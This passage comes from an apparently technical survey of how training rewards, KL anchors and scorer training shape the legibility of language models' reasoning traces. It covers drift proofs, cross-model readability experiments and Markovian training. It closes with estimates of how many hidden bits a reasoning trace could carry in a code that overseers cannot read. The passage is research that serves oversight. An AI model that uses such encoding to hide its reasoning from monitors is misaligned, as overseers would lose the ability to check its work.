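At $\beta = 1$, raising the answer's probability by one percentage point hardly affects the choice of wording. At $\beta = 0.001$, the same improvement can outweigh a large difference in pretrained probability. If the mixed-language derivation started out 400 times less likely than the English one, but gave the answer a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.80, it would end up about 55 times more likely than the English one under expected correctness and about 620 times more likely under log-likelihood.

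The posterior argument fails here because the weight on each thought is now $\pi_0(y^{\ast} \mid x, z)^{1000}$, the probability of producing the target a thousand times in a row after that thought. A thought that makes the target even slightly more likely than another does therefore gets far more weight.

The two rewards differ most when the target is improbable. A small rise $\Delta p$ in the target's probability $p$ adds $\Delta p/\beta$ to the exponent under expected correctness, but about $\Delta p/(p\beta)$ under log-likelihood. The log-likelihood increase is only about 1.25 times the other when $p$ is 0.8, but hundreds of times larger when $p$ is near 0.001.

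The anchor also penalizes unusual words. Suppose a thought contains ten words that are each about 150 times less likely under the pretrained model than the ordinary choice. That lowers the thought's log-probability by about 50, which adds a penalty of 0.05 at $\beta = 0.001$. If the reward is expected correctness, the odd wording offsets this penalty when it raises the success rate by five percentage points. If the reward is log-likelihood, it offsets the penalty when it raises the target's probability by about 5% of its current value, for example from 0.80 to 0.84 or from 0.0100 to 0.0105. On hard questions, where the target's probability is low, odd wording therefore needs to help far less under a likelihood reward.

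The same $\beta$ can have different effects in different experiments, because only its size relative to the reward matters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave a reward of 100 for a correct answer, so unless their code rescales it, a $\beta$ of 0.001 is as weak as a $\beta$ of 0.00001 with a reward of 1. In the earlier example of four correct thoughts, standardising multiplied the differences in log-probability by about 140, which would weaken the anchor by the same factor. A fair test of the two rewards should therefore compare models at the same accuracy or the same distance from the pretrained model, not just at the same $\beta$.

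### When the answer changes too

The figures above assume that training changes only the thoughts. Dymetman's version also lets the answer step change. Summing the best policy over all possible answers gives the probability of each thought, where $p(z)$ is the pretrained model's chance of answering correctly after it:

$$\pi^{\ast}(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,\big[\,1 - p(z) + p(z)\, e^{1/\beta}\,\big]$$

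For small $\beta$ the last term dominates, and the result is close to $\pi_0(z)\,p(z)$, the same posterior that a log-likelihood reward gives at $\beta = 1$. A thought that raises the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.81 has its odds multiplied by 1.0125 instead of 22,000. The rest of the improvement comes from the answer step, because the model becomes almost certain to answer correctly whatever it has written before.

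A network could do this on training questions by memorising the answers, but on new questions it has to get the answer from the thought or work it out internally. Training therefore probably falls somewhere between the two calculations. A likelihood reward that also trains the scorer allows the same shortcut.

Dymetman doubts that training reaches the filtered model anyway, because real networks can't represent every distribution. The paper gives a toy example with five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct:

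| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Close to the filtered model | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Concentrated on one output | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

If the network can only represent the last two policies, the concentrated one scores higher on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.06, because its gain of five points in correctness then outweighs the penalty for moving further from the pretrained model. Dymetman offers this as an explanation for the common finding that training on outcome rewards improves accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the variety of correct solutions.

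Less varied language isn't necessarily worse, since a model could settle on one clear way of writing. But the pretrained model then no longer has much influence on which way that is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty only counteracts the pressure to concentrate on a few outputs, without removing its cause, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

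### Training with no anchor

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested three weights for the KL penalty in RLP. Average accuracy was 42.17% at $\beta = 0$, 41.35% at 0.0001 and 41.44% at 0.001. The penalty also used more memory and slowed each step, so they trained without it. The accuracy differences are less than one point and may be due to chance, especially as the larger penalty did slightly better than the smaller one. They did not compare how readable the thoughts were at the three settings, although the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that directly discourages unusual language.

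Without an anchor to the pretrained model, the posterior argument gives no reason to expect RLP's thoughts to stay legible. If one thought makes the target more probable than any other, a likelihood reward is highest when the model always writes that thought, however strange it is. As Dymetman points out, an outcome reward gives no reason to prefer one mixture of thoughts over another if both always succeed. Some developers who use outcome rewards also drop the anchoring penalty, arguing that it is too restrictive for long reasoning.

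Clark, Martin and Mahowald (October 2026) show in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* how an outcome reward can change wording with and without an anchor. They trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most of the sentences had a shorter and a longer form, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong", and a program accepted either as correct. The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each token. They tested four values of $\lambda$, from 0 to 0.1, with the anchor off ($\beta = 0$) and on ($\beta = 0.04$), and ran each combination three times.

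Without an anchor or a length penalty, the share of short forms ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. The model was trained on correctness alone and both forms earned the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain the preference. This is the random drift expected from the earlier argument about sparse rewards. With any length penalty and no anchor, every run settled almost entirely on the short forms. On the two constructions with an optional "that", the model left the word out more than 98% of the time.

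With $\beta = 0.04$, the preference for short forms grew more gradually. Clark and colleagues derive the expected size of the effect from the same formula for the best policy. If the short form saves $\Delta$ tokens, its log-odds against the long form rise by $\lambda\Delta/\beta$. When the short form saves one token and $\beta = 0.04$, penalties of $\lambda = 0.01$, 0.03 and 0.1 multiply the odds by about 1.3, 2.1 and 12. A model that initially used each form half the time would then use the short one 56%, 68% or 92% of the time. At $\beta = 0.001$, even the smallest penalty would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

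The model also began to omit "that" in constructions it had not practised, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four less closely related constructions, only one shifted ("the old house's roof" for "the roof of the old house"), and only without the anchor. All of these sentences are easy to read, and they come from final answers, not reasoning. The experiment shows that a reward can change grammar a lot when it scores two forms equally or one slightly higher. It does not show that the result becomes illegible, and it did not include a likelihood reward.

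Clark and colleagues link this experiment to a survey of current models. They collected 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, then counted features that slow human readers, including rare word pairs, long strings of nouns, and nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it". For comparison, they machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces unusual wording with common forms. For nearly all the frontier models, the original text contained more rare word pairs than the translated text. In the Olmo family of open models, this gap was larger for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model, and largest for the reasoning model.

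This pattern fits the idea that training after pretraining makes language harder to read, though the Olmo models differ in more than their use of outcome rewards. The trend can also reverse, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had fewer of these features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. Clark and colleagues studied replies to users, so their survey provides little direct evidence about reasoning.

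### A proof about language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to prove that outcome rewards leave thoughts free to drift. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which here means an outcome reward for the final answer. They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

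where $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of thoughts and answers in human language. Nobody can compute that distribution, so the proofs treat it as fixed and unknown. They establish three results:

- Under an outcome reward, drift has no upper limit. From any starting model, there are sequences of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls and whose final drift is as large as one likes.
- Under supervised fine-tuning on complete examples of a question, thought and answer, drift stays below a finite limit as long as the training loss never rises.
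- However high a limit someone sets on drift, some higher limit would allow a higher expected reward.

The proof of the first result mixes the starting model with a second model. For each question, the second model always writes the thought that people are least likely to write, then gives the most likely answer. As its share of the mixture grows, the expected reward never drops below its starting value, while the probability of every other thought approaches zero and drift grows without limit.

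The proof doesn't involve gradients or sampled thoughts, so it doesn't show that training would follow such a path. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that outcome training allows drift but doesn't itself cause it. They also cite *RL's Razor*, which holds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. That tendency might keep the model's thoughts in ordinary language even without a KL penalty. It should also apply to likelihood rewards, because the model still samples its own thoughts.

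Supervised fine-tuning limits how far a model can drift because its loss includes the thought, and that loss would grow without bound as the probability of ordinary thoughts approached zero. The limit in the proof depends on the largest ratio, over every possible text, between the text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. For passages of hundreds of tokens, that ratio could make the limit too loose to matter much in practice.

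#### Drift without a change in the thoughts

The third result sounds the most worrying, since it seems to say that readable thoughts must cost performance. However, the drift may lie entirely in the answers. Suppose a model writes exactly the thoughts a person would. After such a thought, people give the right answer 90% of the time, and the model is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Its drift is

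$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{1-\varepsilon} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}$$

Drift is about 0.14 for an error rate of 1% and about 1.06 for an error rate of one in a million. Once errors are rare, each further tenfold reduction in the error rate adds about 0.23. Drift therefore rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though the wording of the model's thoughts has not changed. A limit on drift may still reduce performance very little, because a model with a drift of 1.06 is already almost perfect.

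Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone, but maintain that it still counts. They argue that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong, and then gave the right answer, it would have to be reading that reasoning in a new way. But the model could instead write the rare human argument that does lead to the right answer. It would then have drifted by their definition, since it no longer writes what people usually write, though a person could still follow its reasoning.

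The definition of drift fits legibility poorly in other ways. A model that writes ordinary human text half the time and gibberish the other half has a drift of at most 0.69. A model that almost always writes the same clear textbook solution can have a very large drift, because it gives nearly zero probability to everything else a person might say. Drift penalises a model for no longer writing things that people write. The KL penalty used in training measures divergence in the opposite direction, so it penalises a model for writing things the pretrained model wouldn't, which is closer to what a reader cares about. If Dymetman's filtered model starts from a model that is right 10% of the time, the divergence between them is 2.3 in the direction used in training and infinite in the other.

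Sullivan and Koller suggest that their third result may explain why R1-Zero's successor performed slightly worse with a language-consistency reward, but adding any second objective would likely have that effect. They leave experiments on this result to a future version of the paper.

#### Would the proofs cover a likelihood reward?

Sullivan and Koller prove nothing about likelihood rewards, so the following is an inference from how their proofs work.

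A likelihood reward also leaves the content of the thought unconstrained if the scorer can change. Once the scorer has learned to predict the targets as well as possible after the thought that people are least likely to write, shifting the policy towards that thought never lowers the reward, so the policy can again drift without limit. If the scorer is frozen at the pretrained model, only thoughts that already help that model predict the target could come to dominate the policy's reasoning.

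Supervised fine-tuning ties the thought to human examples because it raises the likelihood of both the thought and the answer. A likelihood reward doesn't provide this protection, despite also using likelihood, because it measures only the likelihood of the reference answer. The supervised term that Kwiatkowski and colleagues include also covers only the reference answer, so it doesn't provide it either.

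The argument that higher reward requires more drift does not hold for log-likelihood rewards when targets vary. Suppose a weather report continues with "rain" 60% of the time and "sun" 40% of the time. Under an outcome reward, the best strategy is always to predict rain, which is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for predicting each word as often as it occurs. The probability of "sun" therefore falls towards zero, and drift grows without limit. A log-likelihood reward is highest when the model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and sun 0.4. A model with ordinary thoughts and these predictions could reach the highest possible reward at a finite level of drift, and loosening the limit on drift would not increase its reward.

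This advantage shrinks when the data contain one reference answer per question, as in most maths training sets. Log-likelihood and expected outcome reward are then both highest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Even on varied text, the advantage applies only to the predictions, and the wording of the thoughts can still drift.

### Experiments on unfamiliar tasks

If outcome rewards only permit drift, something else must cause it. Sullivan and Koller suggest drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. When a pretrained model can already solve a task, training only has to make the right behaviour more common, and the language can stay the same. But if the task is new to the model, it has to discover behaviour it has never shown, and they expect new ways of writing to appear with it.

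The experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and three small pretrained models: Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion. In separate runs, each model was trained with an outcome reward or by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, with five random seeds for each method. The outcome-reward runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

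Three other small models read the opening part of each thought, without the question, and guessed the answer that the original model went on to give. The part they read ranged from none to nine tenths of the thought. A thought counted as more legible the better they guessed, whether or not the original model's answer was correct. In a separate test, the readers were models of the same type and training method but with different random seeds.

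| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after outcome training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to models trained the same way | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
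| The same, at matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The legibility figures are differences in the area under a curve, and negative values mean the thoughts were less legible after outcome training than after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller don't state the scale of the area, so the direction of a difference is easier to interpret than its size.

Before training, the models often answered the question and then went on to invent new ones, while the program graded only the last answer. The first-answer row counts cases in which the model gave the right answer before continuing. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and roughly two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became less legible than that of their supervised counterparts. Outcome-trained Llama and Gemma models also found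 each other's reasoning harder to follow, which suggests that each run changed the model's language differently, as happened across seeds in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. They cover only three models, and Qwen differs from the others in size and pretraining as well as in familiarity with the task. There are also no legibility scores from before training. The supervised models were trained on worked solutions written for readers, so the gap may have appeared because their reasoning became clearer, not because the outcome-trained models' reasoning drifted.

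The test may also favor reasoning that reaches its answer early, since this gives the reader more information than equally clear reasoning that reaches its answer in the last line. In the comparison between models trained the same way, the readers' own ability could also affect the results, though matching accuracy should reduce that problem.

The example thoughts are mostly plain English. One from the outcome-trained Llama includes the sentence "The cost of the dog is $100", when $100 was the price of grooming it. A reader can notice the mistake. Other thoughts are repetitive or stilted. Sullivan and Koller accept that none of them are nearly as illegible as the reasoning reported in some frontier models.

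*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* offers a partial check on the hypothesis that learning something new damages legibility. Both of its measures of reasoning rose reliably only on tasks where outcome training improved accuracy by more than 50 points, whereas the hypothesis might lead one to expect verifiability to suffer most where a model learned most. But a large gain isn't always new behaviour, as Qwen's gain shows, so the two studies may not conflict.

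Sullivan and Koller compare outcome training with supervised training, and no similar experiment has included a likelihood reward. If they are right about unfamiliar tasks, the choice of reward could matter most there, because correct answers are improbable on those tasks. An outcome reward produces no update when every sampled answer in a group is wrong, which is how Sullivan and Koller explain why Gemma, the weakest model, drifted less than Llama. A log-likelihood reward would still rank Gemma's thoughts on those questions, and with a weak anchor or none, it would respond strongly to very small differences between them.

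## Who has to understand the thought

A KL penalty discourages unusual wording, whether or not that wording is useful. A thought's wording also depends on which model reads it, because the thought is rewarded only if some model can use it to produce or predict the target. If that model was trained on human text and then stays fixed, it should keep favouring wording that was informative in that text. If it changes along with the model that writes the thoughts, the two may develop conventions that no one else understands.

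### Three kinds of scorer

A frozen scorer can't learn new meanings for words because its parameters are fixed. A coded thought such as "Lantern 3, orchard 2, so harbour 5" would therefore help it no more at the end of training than at the beginning. Freezing the scorer doesn't guarantee clear reasoning, though, because a fixed network may respond to odd phrases that mean little to a person, and a thought that just repeats the target would score very well.

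Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) had to deal with that kind of repetition in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, where they gave a "teacher" model both a question and its solution and trained it to write an explanation connecting the two. A separate "student" model read the question and the explanation, and the teacher's reward rose with the log-probability the student gave the solution. This training updated only the teacher. To discourage it from copying out the solution, they subtracted a KL penalty for words the student wouldn't expect from the question and the explanation so far. The penalty gives extra weight to the least expected step, so one unexplained leap still counts in a long explanation.

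Students fine-tuned on about 17,000 of these explanations averaged 49.5% on three maths and science benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for students trained on the edited reasoning of a much larger model. The explanations evidently helped a model learn. But the teacher and the student that scored it were both Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, so wording that suited one might suit the other for reasons that don't apply to people.

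In RLP, the policy scores its own thoughts, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't train it directly to read them. How it reads thoughts changes only as a side effect of learning to write them. If such a change makes a phrase more useful to the network, the next round of training will reinforce that phrase.

A jointly trained scorer also learns to predict the target from whatever thoughts the policy writes. The supervised term that Kwiatkowski and colleagues keep in their update has this effect:

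$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\underbrace{\log \pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)}_{\text{changes the writing}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z)}_{\text{changes the reading}}\big]$$

The writing term makes thoughts more common if the network can already use them, and the reading term makes the network better at using the thoughts it has just written. If "lantern" starts to appear in place of "departure", the reading term trains the network on what usually follows "lantern", and the writing term then reinforces that word more strongly.

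### How writing and reading adapt to each other

Joint training doesn't necessarily favour a private language. Suppose a model writes a plain thought 90% of the time and a shorthand one 10%. The network assigns the target a probability of 0.5 after the plain thought and 0.6 after the shorthand. If the scorer were frozen and there were no anchor, training would gradually replace the plain thought with the shorthand.

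With joint training, the network gets nine times as much training in predicting the target from the plain thought as from the shorthand. If it learns to use each kind of thought separately, one gradient step of size 1 on the log-odds raises the target's probability after the plain thought from 0.50 to 0.61. The probability after the shorthand rises only from 0.60 to 0.61, and the shorthand's share of thoughts barely changes. The target is now very slightly more likely after the plain thought, and the difference grows with further steps.

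The same arithmetic would preserve the shorthand if it were the common form, even if the plain thought had started out slightly more useful. So joint training tends to entrench whatever wording is already common, which at the start is mostly ordinary language. If random drift or a weak anchor lets the wording shift, a jointly trained scorer will adapt to the new wording, while a frozen one would keep rewarding whatever helped it before. Real networks don't learn to read each kind of thought separately, so training on plain thoughts may also improve or damage their reading of shorthand.

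*Emergent Communication* (2022) analyses a similar process in Lewis games, in which a speaker describes something to a listener who receives only the message. Applied to a model that must predict an answer from its thought alone, the paper's decomposition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y^{\ast} \mid z)\big] = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid z)\big)\big]$$

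Here $P(y \mid z)$ is how often each answer is correct when the model writes the thought $z$. The first term, an entropy, is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect reader. It is zero for any unambiguous code, including one in which "lantern" always means 5. The second term is the penalty for misreading the thought. If the scorer is frozen, training can reduce misreading only by changing the thoughts to fit how the scorer already reads. Joint training can instead change how the scorer reads them.

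### Outcome training also teaches the model to read

Having the model read its own thoughts isn't peculiar to likelihood rewards. Writing $p(z)$ for the probability of the correct answer after thought $z$, and assuming exact matching, the average gradient under an outcome reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + p(z)\, \nabla \log \pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z)\big]$$

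This also has a writing term and a reading term, but the reading term is now weighted by $p(z)$, so the model learns mostly from thoughts that already lead it to the right answer. If an unfamiliar notation leads to the right answer 1% of the time, the reading term has one hundredth of the weight it has under the jointly trained log-probability reward. That reward could therefore teach a network to understand a new notation much sooner.

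| Method | What reads the thought | Training for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues' teachers | A separate student model | None from the teacher's reward |
| RLP | The network that wrote it | None directly, only side effects |
| Log-probability reward with both gradient terms | The network that wrote it | Equal weight for every sampled thought |
| Outcome reward | The network that wrote it | More weight for thoughts that already work |

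Ordinary outcome training lets a model's writing and reading of thoughts adapt to each other more directly than RLP does. This may help explain why Sullivan and Koller found that models from separate outcome-trained runs had trouble following each other's reasoning. A likelihood reward isn't automatically riskier because a model scores its own thoughts, since the risk also depends on whether the developer trains that model to read them.

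### Markovian training

In most reasoning models, the answer step can use the question as well as the thought, so the model may ignore the thought. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, removed the question before the answer step. They call the method Markovian because the answer depends on the past only through the current state, which is the thought. The reward is

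$$R = \log \pi(y^{\ast} \mid z) - \log \pi_0(y^{\ast} \mid z_0)$$

The first part of the reward is the trained model's log-probability for the correct answer after its thought. The second is the frozen starting model's log-probability for that answer after its own thought, $z_0$. Each batch contains many thoughts on one question but only one $z_0$, so the frozen model's score cancels when the program standardises the rewards, just as RLP's baseline cancels. Only the trained model's score therefore affects the standardised rewards, and the gradient includes the reading term. The frozen model still influences the wording through a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1.

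The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and kept its thoughts short, with limits such as 100 tokens on GSM8K and 50 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The comparison models used the same likelihood reward but had the question in context when answering.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question hidden, no reading term | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
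| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 62.0% | 70.2% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with most of the drop on MMLU and GSM8K. The starting scores are low partly because of the set-up. In one arithmetic example, the untrained model filled its thought with general advice about adding numbers and never reached a total. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to fit the necessary facts and working into a small space.

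The variant with no reading term is useful because it has RLP's kind of scorer. Joint training was better by 4.6 points on average but worse by 5.1 on GSM8K, so learning to read its own thoughts doesn't always make a model more accurate. Viteri and colleagues compared these variants only on how well they predicted the answers. If they had also given the thoughts to people or other models, they could have tested directly whether joint training produces private conventions.

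#### Damaging the thoughts

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the models relied on their thoughts by deleting tokens from the thoughts, replacing letters or digits, and cutting text from the beginning or end. On Wikipedia passages, where the model had to predict the next 100 tokens, these kinds of damage lowered the log-probability of the true text more when the earlier passage was hidden than when it was visible. The difference averaged 0.24 when they damaged 20% of the thought and 0.98 when they damaged all of it.

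Damage also reduced accuracy more for the hidden-question models on most of the other tasks. The extra loss was 25 points on ARC-Challenge, 11 on SVAMP, and about 5 on GSM8K, while on arithmetic the visible-question model lost slightly more. Much of this follows from the design, since a model that can still see the question can use it when the thought is damaged. Fragility also doesn't indicate that a thought is readable, because damage would hurt a reader of a private code too, who also needs the right symbols in the right places.

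### Giving the thoughts to other models

Viteri and colleagues conclude that their models' thoughts contain reasoning in natural language, because the thoughts also became more useful to other models. As Llama trained on GSM8K, they had Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 score its thoughts, which became more useful to all three as they became more useful to Llama. On Wikipedia, Mistral's thoughts likewise became more useful to Llama. They give particular weight to the GPT-2 result because they consider GPT-2 too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message.

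The result is evidence against a code that only Llama could read, because Mistral and GPT-2 had no chance to learn any new meanings Llama might have picked up during training. But the published examples suggest that a thought could help another model simply by stating the answer. In the arithmetic example, the trained model adds the numbers one at a time and then writes "The answer is 761." A GSM8K example about two frogs ends by stating the correct difference of 108 pounds. GPT-2 only has to copy the number, and it would presumably do just as well if the reasoning before that number were gibberish.

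Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how often copying could explain this kind of success. They cut each thought from three models into ten parts and gave progressively longer portions to four weaker models, which had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning first in the other.

On AIME problems, when the weaker model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only once the portion contained the correct number. When it could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. The borrowed thought contributed little to some of these earlier successes, since the weaker models could solve between 16% and 46% of the problems alone. A likelihood reward resembles the immediate-answer condition because the program attaches the target directly after the thought, leaving no room for more reasoning. The scores Viteri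 and colleagues collected have the same limitation. GSM8K is easier than AIME, though, so their other models may have been able to complete a final step themselves.

Copying matters less on some other tasks. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, 64% of the first correct immediate answers came before the answer appeared in the thought. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to the weaker models' prior knowledge.

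#### Tests without the answer

Roytburg and colleagues gave partial thoughts from 12 reasoning models to two small models and ranked the 12 by how much their thoughts helped. The ranking stayed fairly similar when they excluded every portion in which the correct answer had appeared, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. Copying the answer therefore doesn't explain most of the differences between the 12 models.

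They also found that more accurate models tended to write less helpful thoughts, though the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third on accuracy, ranked first and third. These models differ in much more than their rewards, so we can't infer from the ranking how outcome training affected any of them.

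*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) looked at outcome training more directly. Pal, Bau and Singh used another model to remove explicit answers from thoughts, then measured how often five reasoning models reached the same answer after reading the same thought. On medical calculations, agreement rose from 25% with no thought to as much as 66% with one. After they trained two small models with outcome rewards, agreement among the five readers rose from 11% to 39% for thoughts from one model, and from 25% to 46% for thoughts from the other.

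So outcome training doesn't always make reasoning less usable by other models. This needn't conflict with the results of Sullivan and Koller, who compared outcome training with supervised training, whereas Pal and colleagues compared models before and after outcome training. Agreement among the five readers also doesn't prove that they understood the reasoning, since a thought that leads firmly to a wrong answer can make them all agree. For one of the two trained models, the readers' accuracy didn't improve.

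*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested whether part of a thought is useful only for understanding the model that wrote it. Llama's thoughts improved a judge model's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. The gap might come from private wording, but it could also arise in plain English, because a thought that leads to Llama's answer is a poor guide to what a model that disagrees with Llama would answer.

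#### Models and people as readers

Two small studies with human participants give different impressions of whether thoughts that suit models also suit people. Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate thoughts produced in four ways. The kinds of thought that led models to agree more often also tended to get higher ratings for clarity. This is weak evidence because there were only four kinds, and the participants rated the thoughts without having to use them.

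Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models on different kinds of reasoning about dates and events. Fine-tuning on R1's original thoughts led to the highest accuracy in three of the four models. In a separate study, 100 people each rated one kind of reasoning, and R1's thoughts received the lowest ratings. Participants gave them 3.46 out of 5 for being able to follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for summaries of the same thoughts and 4.84 for explanations generated by a simple program.

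Learning from a text during fine-tuning is different from using it to answer one question, so Bhambri and colleagues haven't shown that a thought can help a scorer while confusing a person. Their participants also found R1's thoughts far more demanding, which may partly reflect length. But the study is a good reason not to substitute a model's success with a text for human ratings. Llama, Mistral, GPT-2 and similar models were all trained to predict the next token in large collections of human text, and they may all be less hindered by repetition or disorder than people are.

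Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that studies with human readers remain to be done. A useful study would remove the final answer from each thought and test whether people solve more problems with the thought than without it.

### Does hiding the question make thoughts clearer?

Hiding the question gives the model an incentive to include facts it might otherwise leave out. In the frog problem, the trained model restates that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds and is ten times as heavy as the smallest, then divides and subtracts in complete sentences. A person could follow this without seeing the question. The restated facts add little for someone monitoring the model, who normally has the question too. The calculations are more useful. Viteri and colleagues report that arithmetic thoughts changed during training from a list of numbers with a wrong total to a series of correct sums.

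The limit on length works in the opposite direction. In the Wikipedia experiments, a 50-token thought had to replace 200 tokens of context, which rewards the model for packing in as much predictive information as it can. In one example, the trained model wrote the heading "Compressed text" and then closely paraphrased the passage's definition of cell death. The result is readable but is a summary rather than reasoning. A tighter limit could favour abbreviations that the jointly trained scorer learns to expand. Viteri and colleagues used one default limit for each task in their main comparisons, so their results don't show at what length that might begin.

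The shortest sufficient thought is the answer itself. A model that can work out "108" while reading the question can write that number alone and earn nearly the full reward. Viteri and colleagues argue that the model needs to write out its reasoning on hard problems because it can't finish the calculation that early. They accept that the method guarantees only that the thought is sufficient for the answer, and that a model could in principle find the answer first and then write a justification. A more capable model could find the answer first on more problems, so hiding the question would put less pressure on it to show its working.

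The experiments also can't separate the effect of hiding the question from that of the KL penalty. Viteri and colleagues credit the penalty and the tendencies of gradient descent with discouraging hidden codes, but none of the variants they describe removes the penalty. They did not train a model with an outcome reward either. Their readable examples show that reasoning can stay in plain English when the scorer is trained jointly and a KL penalty is applied, at least in runs of about ten hours that adjusted only a small set of added weights.

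## How much hidden information a thought could carry

A thought could read well and help other models, as the thoughts from Markovian training did, and still contain a code that only the network that wrote it can decode. Whether either reward could produce such a code depends partly on how much hidden information ordinary text can carry.

### The capacity of a thought

There are usually several ways to word the same idea. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", and the sentence means the same either way, the choice can carry one bit of information, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. The capacity of a thought is its length in tokens multiplied by $h$, the average number of bits of free choice per token:

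$$C = |z| \times h$$

Free choice here means choice that doesn't change what the thought tells an ordinary reader.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, give figures that help estimate $h$. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers to general instructions contained about 783 bits of choice in 1,274 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is 2.5 bits per token, though most of this choice is presumably about what to say rather than how to word it. At a cautious 0.1 bit of free choice per token, a thought of 2,048 tokens, the limit in RLP, could carry about 205 bits.

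Specifying the target takes $-\log_2 \pi(y^{\ast} \mid x)$ bits beyond what the model can predict from the context alone. If the model considered every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 equally likely, specifying the next one would take about 17 bits. The table applies a rate of 1.6 bits per token to the proof, based on the perplexity of 3.04 that Llama reached on proofs in Meta's study, and assumes the same rate for the chapter.

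| Target | Bits needed | Length of thought needed at 0.1 bit per token |
|---|---|---|
| A token that already has a probability of 0.2 | 2.3 | 23 tokens |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 10 | 100 tokens |
| Any token from a vocabulary of 150,000 | 17 | 172 tokens |
| A proof of 300 tokens | 480 | 4,800 tokens |
| A chapter of 5,000 tokens | 8,000 | 80,000 tokens |

Capacity therefore rarely limits how much a thought can hide about a short target, whichever reward the developer uses. It does limit this for long targets, although a likelihood reward would still favor hiding part of the text. For example, 205 hidden bits about the proof could raise its log-probability by up to 142 nats. But likelihood rewards often shorten thoughts to a few tokens when answers are long, and four tokens at 0.1 bits each hold only 0.4 bits.

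### What the model knows when it writes

A code is useful only if the model has something to put in it, and under both rewards the model writes its thought before it sees the target. Hatamizadeh and colleagues express this for RLP as independence between the thought and the true next token, given the context:

$$p(z, y^{\ast} \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\, p^{\ast}(y^{\ast} \mid x)$$

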